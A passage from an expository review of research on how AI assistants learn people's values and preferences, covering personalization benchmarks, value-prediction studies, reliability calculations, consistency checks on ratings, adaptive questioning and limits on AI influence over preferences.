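Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat stored preferences as rules for every situation. But one instruction removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, so that model could usually identify where a joke belonged but didn't do so without being instructed. The test is also easier than learning about a particular person, because the researchers left out cases on which people might reasonably disagree. General knowledge of manners is enough for an assistant to keep jokes out of a letter to a tax office, but it would need information about a particular user, Ann, to predict that she jokes with her accountant,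 who is an old friend.

Extending a preference to a new subject comes closer to learning a value. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons and may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. In its tests with 100 invented users, models did worse when users hinted at preferences instead of stating them, and had further trouble applying preferences to new subjects. More encouragingly, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varied greatly between tasks.

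### What an AI guesses and what people say

When studying real people, researchers have to compare an AI's guesses with what those people report about themselves. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion over several weeks, sending about 159 messages each. An AI model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-question survey.

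The AI gave the same answer as the person 30 per cent of the time and was within one point on the six-point scale 64 per cent of the time. An AI could often come this close by giving everyone the same typical answers. Yun and colleagues also report a measure of agreement that corrects for this, on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It averages only about 0.25 across the 19 values. Agreement was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). For freedom of thought, three-quarters of the AI's answers were within one point, but agreement was only 0.01, which means the AI could hardly tell one person from another on this value.

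The AI tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. The chats may also have given people few reasons to mention tradition or power, and the AI sometimes treated silence about a value as evidence that the person didn't care about it. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading its explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. In another case, the AI cited a cheap kebab as evidence that someone didn't care about wealth.

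A learner should treat a value that someone hasn't mentioned as unknown. Chatting with a friendly companion is only one kind of situation, and it may give people little reason to discuss national security.

The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. When people compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 5 of the 20 thought the AI's profile described them better. Some later realised they had misread survey questions.

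### People, data or models?

Unstable preferences can't explain the failures in the tests with invented users, because the researchers gave those users definite preferences and made any changes in them part of the test. Real people sometimes change their answers when they judge the same pair again, so an assistant for real users would face that noise in addition to the difficulties it already has with invented users.

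The ambiguity in the Deep Value Benchmark comes from data that don't vary enough, and the problem with Ann's short answers comes from data that omit the situation. A better model could make more sensible guesses in both cases, but it couldn't extract information that isn't there. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. A million more ratings from Ann, with no record of whether she was at her desk, would only make the reward model's estimate of the 70 per cent more precise.

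In the other benchmarks, models fail mainly because they generalise badly. The past conversations contained the relevant preference, and people had checked that users expressed it, yet models often used one from the wrong context. The models that put jokes in formal letters didn't need more evidence about the user, since in some cases an instruction was enough to stop most of them. These failures may become rarer as models improve. But even a model that never confused Dr Chen with Dr Park would have to guess what Ann wants in a situation unlike any it has seen, and how well it guessed would depend on whether it had learned her reasons or only her habits.

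## How can a learner tell a stable value from the effect of a situation?

An assistant that plans what to observe is more likely to learn Ann's reasons, and not only her habits. With ten observations, it could watch her ten times in one kind of situation or once in each of ten kinds. Generalizability theory, the statistical method used to divide Ann's tips into parts, shows how much the assistant would learn from each plan.

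### How to spend ten observations

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes two steps. Researchers first estimate how much variance comes from each source, then use the estimates to calculate how reliable other designs would be. Suppose that, leaving aside the general effect of situations, the person accounts for 0.2 of the variance, the person-by-situation interaction for 0.4 and error for 0.4. The reliability of a person's average is then

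person / (person + interaction / number of situations + error / number of observations)

A single observation has a reliability of 0.20. Ten repeats in one situation raise it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.04), or 0.31, and further repeats there could never raise it above 0.33. One observation in each of ten situations gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.71, which matches the Spearman–Brown formula.

| How the learner spends ten observations | Reliability for general tendency | Reliability for behaviour in each observed situation |
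|---|---|---|
| Ten in one situation | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Five in each of two | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Two in each of five | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| One in each of ten | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The last column applies when a learner only has to estimate how Ann behaves in a situation it has observed, so the interaction counts as signal. For example, an assistant that will only handle her dinners with friends should observe ten of those dinners.

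Assessments of clinical skill show the same pattern. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, three raters each scored a student twice, and differences between raters accounted for 59 per cent of the variance. Its estimates imply a reliability of about 0.3 for ten scores from one rater, and about 0.75 for one score from each of ten raters. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* found that reliability depended more on the number of simulated emergencies than on the number of raters. Ten emergencies with one rater each gave a reliability of 0.61.

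Real shares can be less favourable than the invented ones. With the shares Lakey reports for anxiety, ten situations would give a reliability just under 0.5 if everything else except the situation's general effect were error.

The calculation also assumes that everyone meets the same situations. If each user meets different ones, the general effects of those situations add to the error. With a situation variance of 0.2, the 0.71 would fall to 0.67. In *Beyond classical metrics*, Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) warn of another problem, the "hidden facet", a source of variation that a study samples at only one level. If the assistant observed Ann in all ten situations during one good week at work, it might mistake her good mood for generosity.

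Repeats are still necessary to separate the interaction from error. Developers can estimate the size of the interaction from a few repeats per user across many users. If people's scores correlate at 0.2 across different situations and at 0.6 when a situation recurs, the estimate is the difference, 0.4. But to learn Ann's own rule, the assistant needs repeats from her, preferably in a different month.

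The format of a question can also count as a situation. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked AI models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, in five prompt formats. Among the five models with enough usable answers, only 12 per cent of the variance that distinguished the models' preferences was consistent across formats. Hung estimated that a reliability of 0.80 would require about 38 formats. Researchers could use the same design to measure how much of a person's apparent preference depends on the question format, though results from five AI models are little evidence about people.

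### Four checks on an answer

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searches two sets of ratings for contradictions and proposes four checks on whether an answer reflects a real preference.

| Check | Failure it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question on another day | The person has no settled opinion | The wording or order affects both answers in the same way |
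| Reword the question | The wording produced the answer | Both wordings share a bias |
| Reverse the order of the options | The person takes the first acceptable option | The answer depends on the wording |
| Ask several questions about one value | An opinion about one case isn't part of a broader value | The person understands the value differently from other people |

A rater who always picks the answer on the left would always pass the first check if the order stayed the same, but would always fail the third. Developers therefore need more than one check, but they should change one thing at a time. If they reword a question and reverse the options together, they can't tell which change altered the answer.

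None of the four checks changes the kind of answer people give, so they can miss a conflict between prices and choices. The student priced the riskier bet higher all three times but always chose the safer one. He could have passed every check on his prices and every check on his choices, because the conflict appears only when you compare the two.

Consistency checks also can't detect when people consistently interpret a question differently from one another. Suppose Ann thinks a "helpful" answer is an informative one, and Ben thinks it is one that offers emotional support. Each gives the same ratings a month later, when the question is reworded, and when the order is reversed. A developer might conclude that they want different things from an assistant, when they may only disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the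 question, or testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. Consistency checks can't detect lasting mistakes either. Someone who always overestimates the chance of a burglary will consistently choose too much insurance.

Running all the checks on every question would be expensive, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking a small sample. A small sample works better for judging a whole dataset than for judging one rater. Suppose a rater contradicts himself on a quarter of repeated questions. With ten repeats, there is a 24 per cent chance that he will do so at most once, and so look reliable. Ten repeats from each of a thousand such raters would give a precise estimate of their average rate of contradiction.

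Some clues are easier to collect. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth at least twice between two AI answers were more likely to disagree with other raters, which suggests that they were undecided. The same raters showed no bias towards the first or second answer, so reversing the order won't always reveal a problem. The strength of a preference is another clue. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested AI models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better", because judgements of "slightly better" were less repeatable. This reduces noise but discards the close calls, which often reveal the most about how people trade one value off against another.

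### Weights that change with the context

If Ann's answers pass the checks but differ between situations, a learner needs a model that allows for the difference. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose one in which a person's values stay the same but their importance depends on the context. An option's score is

score = sum over all values of weight in this context × how well the option serves the value

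Suppose Ann is choosing between a motorway and a country road, and cares about efficiency and the environment. The motorway scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.3 for the environment, and the country road scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| | Weight on efficiency | Weight on the environment | Motorway | Country road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business trip | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Leisure trip | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
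| Average of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A learner with fixed weights might conclude that Ann doesn't care which road she takes, even though she has a clear preference on every trip.

The model has no separate term for a person's average weights, but a learner could add one and treat each context as an adjustment to it. For a kind of trip it had never seen, the learner would start from Ann's average of 0.5 and move part of the way towards what it observed, as it did with her solitary tips.

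The model assumes that everyone in a society agrees on how well each option serves each value. If Ann judges a road's environmental effect by its noise but the model uses carbon emissions, the model will misestimate how much she cares about the environment. The weights on the values can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the model can't represent someone who opposes a value or who cares more about everything in an emergency.

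A flexible model can also overfit, or treat chance variation as a pattern. If the time of day is part of the context, the model could give Ann different values at 9:00 and 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest allowing only a few groups of contexts, or requiring simple rules that a person can read. Predicting later trips would be a good test. If separate weights for business and leisure reflect a real rule, they should predict later trips of both kinds better than Ann's average weights do.

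Nobody seems to have run this test on people yet. The 2025 proposal reports no experiments. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method in two simulations, but each agent's weights were fixed. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) used data on travel choices, and a single set of weights matched about 81 per cent of the average person's choices. But each traveller's recorded context, including the purpose of the trip, never changed, so the data can't show whether a commuter who values comfort would still value it on holiday.

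### Asking for reasons

A person's reasons for a choice can help a learner predict their preferences in situations it has never observed. The patient whose doctors all explained treatments and all worked in family medicine could have said which of the two mattered to her.

There is little evidence on how much reasons improve predictions. Raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* gave a reason for each choice, such as that an answer was more accurate or more concise. The link between these reasons and agreement among raters fell just short of statistical significance. Agreement among raters also doesn't show whether Ann's reason predicts her own next choice.

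The study of 80 habits suggests that people can be wrong about their reasons, so a learner should treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. If Ann says she tips more with friends because a large table is more work for the server, the learner can check whether she also tips more at a large table of strangers.

Asking whether Ann endorses the difference helps determine what the assistant should do, even if it doesn't improve predictions. If she tips to impress her friends but wishes she didn't, that reason would predict her behaviour well, but an assistant that helped her tip that way would act against her considered view.

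### Choosing the next question

A learner can save time by choosing each question based on the previous answers. Amin and Singh's method does this to narrow down how much Ann values dinner with her parents, on a scale from 0 (dinner alone) to 1 (dinner with friends). Once an answer shows that the value is at least 0.5, the learner stops asking about lower values.

Suppose she then quarrels with her parents and the value drops to 0.3. Every later answer will point to the bottom of the remaining range, and the learner will grow more confident that the value is 0.5. It will never find the true value, because it no longer asks about values below 0.5. Randomly chosen questions would be less efficient at first, but some of them would reveal the change.

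Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this problem with simulated people, who compared pairs of cases with 3 to 15 features. Some changed their preferences partway through, for example by relying on only one feature or adopting entirely new weights. The researchers compared choosing questions at random with two adaptive methods.

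Before preferences changed, the adaptive methods always predicted choices better than random questions did. With five features, the better adaptive method usually recovered quickly after the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Drastic changes in preferences caused the most trouble.

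The kind of noise also mattered. The better adaptive method kept its advantage when simulated people wavered mainly between nearly equal options, but mostly lost it when their weights varied from one question to the next. The advantage also shrank when people used features the learner couldn't observe or rules its model couldn't represent.

These results come from simulations, so they show when adaptive questioning can fail, but not how often it fails with people. Keswani and colleagues also note that someone may hold stable values but apply them inconsistently to particular cases. It would be sensible for a learner to include some randomly chosen questions and repeat a few early ones before relying on the original answers.

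### When the preference itself changes

Ann's quarrel changed her preference, but an assistant can also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a model by Carroll and colleagues (2024) in which a person's reward function is part of the state of the world, so the AI's actions can alter it.

Suppose Ann likes quiet restaurants, and an assistant keeps recommending fashionable ones until she prefers them. The assistant chose badly by her old preferences and well by her new ones, but it created the new ones. Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods implicitly give priority to preferences from a particular time. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the preferences people showed in their original behaviour, RLHF on the judgements they make after an interaction, and recommendation systems that aim for immediate engagement on what people want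 at that moment.

One cautious rule would let an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often few other actions would. For example, an assistant would probably have to avoid introducing Ann to jazz if she might later regret the evenings she spent on it. The model makes the problem precise, but someone still has to decide which of Ann's preferences should count.

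Kanwal and Tran propose dividing preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They suggest five limits on an AI that influences these layers:

- It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The AI should not change the person's preferences too far or too fast.
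- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The third limit compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no AI. Suppose Ann's taste for novelty would have stayed at 0.40 without the assistant, but rises to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 over three months with it. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, totaling 0.30. If the limits were 0.20 for any one month and 0.25 in total, the assistant would exceed the total limit without exceeding the monthly one.

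Nobody can observe what Ann would have wanted without the assistant. Developers could withhold the assistant from a random group of users and compare their average preferences with those of other users, but this would not show how it changed Ann. Her endorsement of her current preferences isn't enough on its own either, because she would be judging them with preferences the assistant helped to create.

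The layers fit the evidence that people's values are more stable than their individual actions. But a learner could misuse them by attributing every choice that conflicts with its account of a person's values to a short-term want, and then no evidence could correct that account. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure the layers or where to set the limits, and they report no experiments.

They do cite evidence that online platforms affect people. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised. Both studies are about social media, not personal assistants, and neither shows a lasting change in values.

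Asking people to choose can change what they prefer. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. So if Ann gives the same answer twice, she may have had a preference all along, or her first answer may have helped to form one.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) think AI systems should depend less on individual preferences. As Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, they think an AI should resemble a tool built for a particular purpose and follow norms that the people it affects could agree on. For example, an AI tax adviser should refuse to hide Ann's income even if she has wanted to hide it for years. Her preference would be stable, but it would still be a poor guide to how a tax adviser should behave.

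This view also makes some instability less important. The adviser doesn't need to know whether Ann is honest in every part of her life, because the same rule applies to every client. People can also read and criticise a written rule, which is difficult with the scores inside a reward model.

Li cites no measurements over time that would show whether such norms are more stable than preferences. The text of a professional code may last for decades while people's interpretation of it changes. Doctors and nurses share principles such as respect for patients' autonomy, but Li suggests that nurses may emphasise care for the whole person and doctors diagnosis and treatment. When researchers asked people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules an AI should follow, the rules these people gave differed from those of developers.

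Asking many people makes a norm more reliable because independent errors tend to average out. If each answer has an independent error with a variance of 0.4, the average of 100 answers has an error variance of 0.004. But averaging won't remove the effect of wording that pushes everyone in the same direction, so a committee that writes norms needs to check its questions as carefully as an assistant does.

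Role norms also allow for preferences. A doctor who respects autonomy has to find out what the patient wants, and a travel assistant's role requires it to know which road Ann likes. An assistant can learn from norms when to follow her preferences, but not what those preferences are.

### What each method costs and assumes

| Method | Main cost | Assumption it can't check by itself |
|---|---|---|
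| Varied situations | Access to enough different situations | Future situations will resemble the ones it sampled |
| Consistency checks | Extra answers about familiar subjects | People understand the question as its author does |
| Context-dependent weights | Many choices per person, with a record of the context | Everyone agrees how well each option serves each value |
| Reasons and endorsement | The person's time and attention | People know their reasons and report them honestly |
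| Adaptive questions | More computing, but fewer questions | Preferences stay the same during the questioning |
| Limits on influence | A comparison group without the AI | The baseline shows how the person would have changed |
| Role norms | Negotiation and regular revision | The people consulted speak for everyone affected |

A learner can use some of these methods to check the assumptions behind others. It can test a stated reason in new situations, and it can repeat questions to detect when adaptive questions have become out of date. But it can't get the normative assumptions it needs from observation alone.

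The checks use up questions the assistant could have asked about new situations, but the loss is modest. Suppose it can ask Ann 20 questions. With the invented variances, asking about 20 different situations would measure her general tendency with a reliability of 0.83. The assistant could instead ask about 12 situations, repeat four of those questions a month later, and use the last four to ask her why her answers differed. The 12 situations alone would give a reliability of 0.75, and the assistant would also have some evidence about which differences last and which ones Ann would defend.
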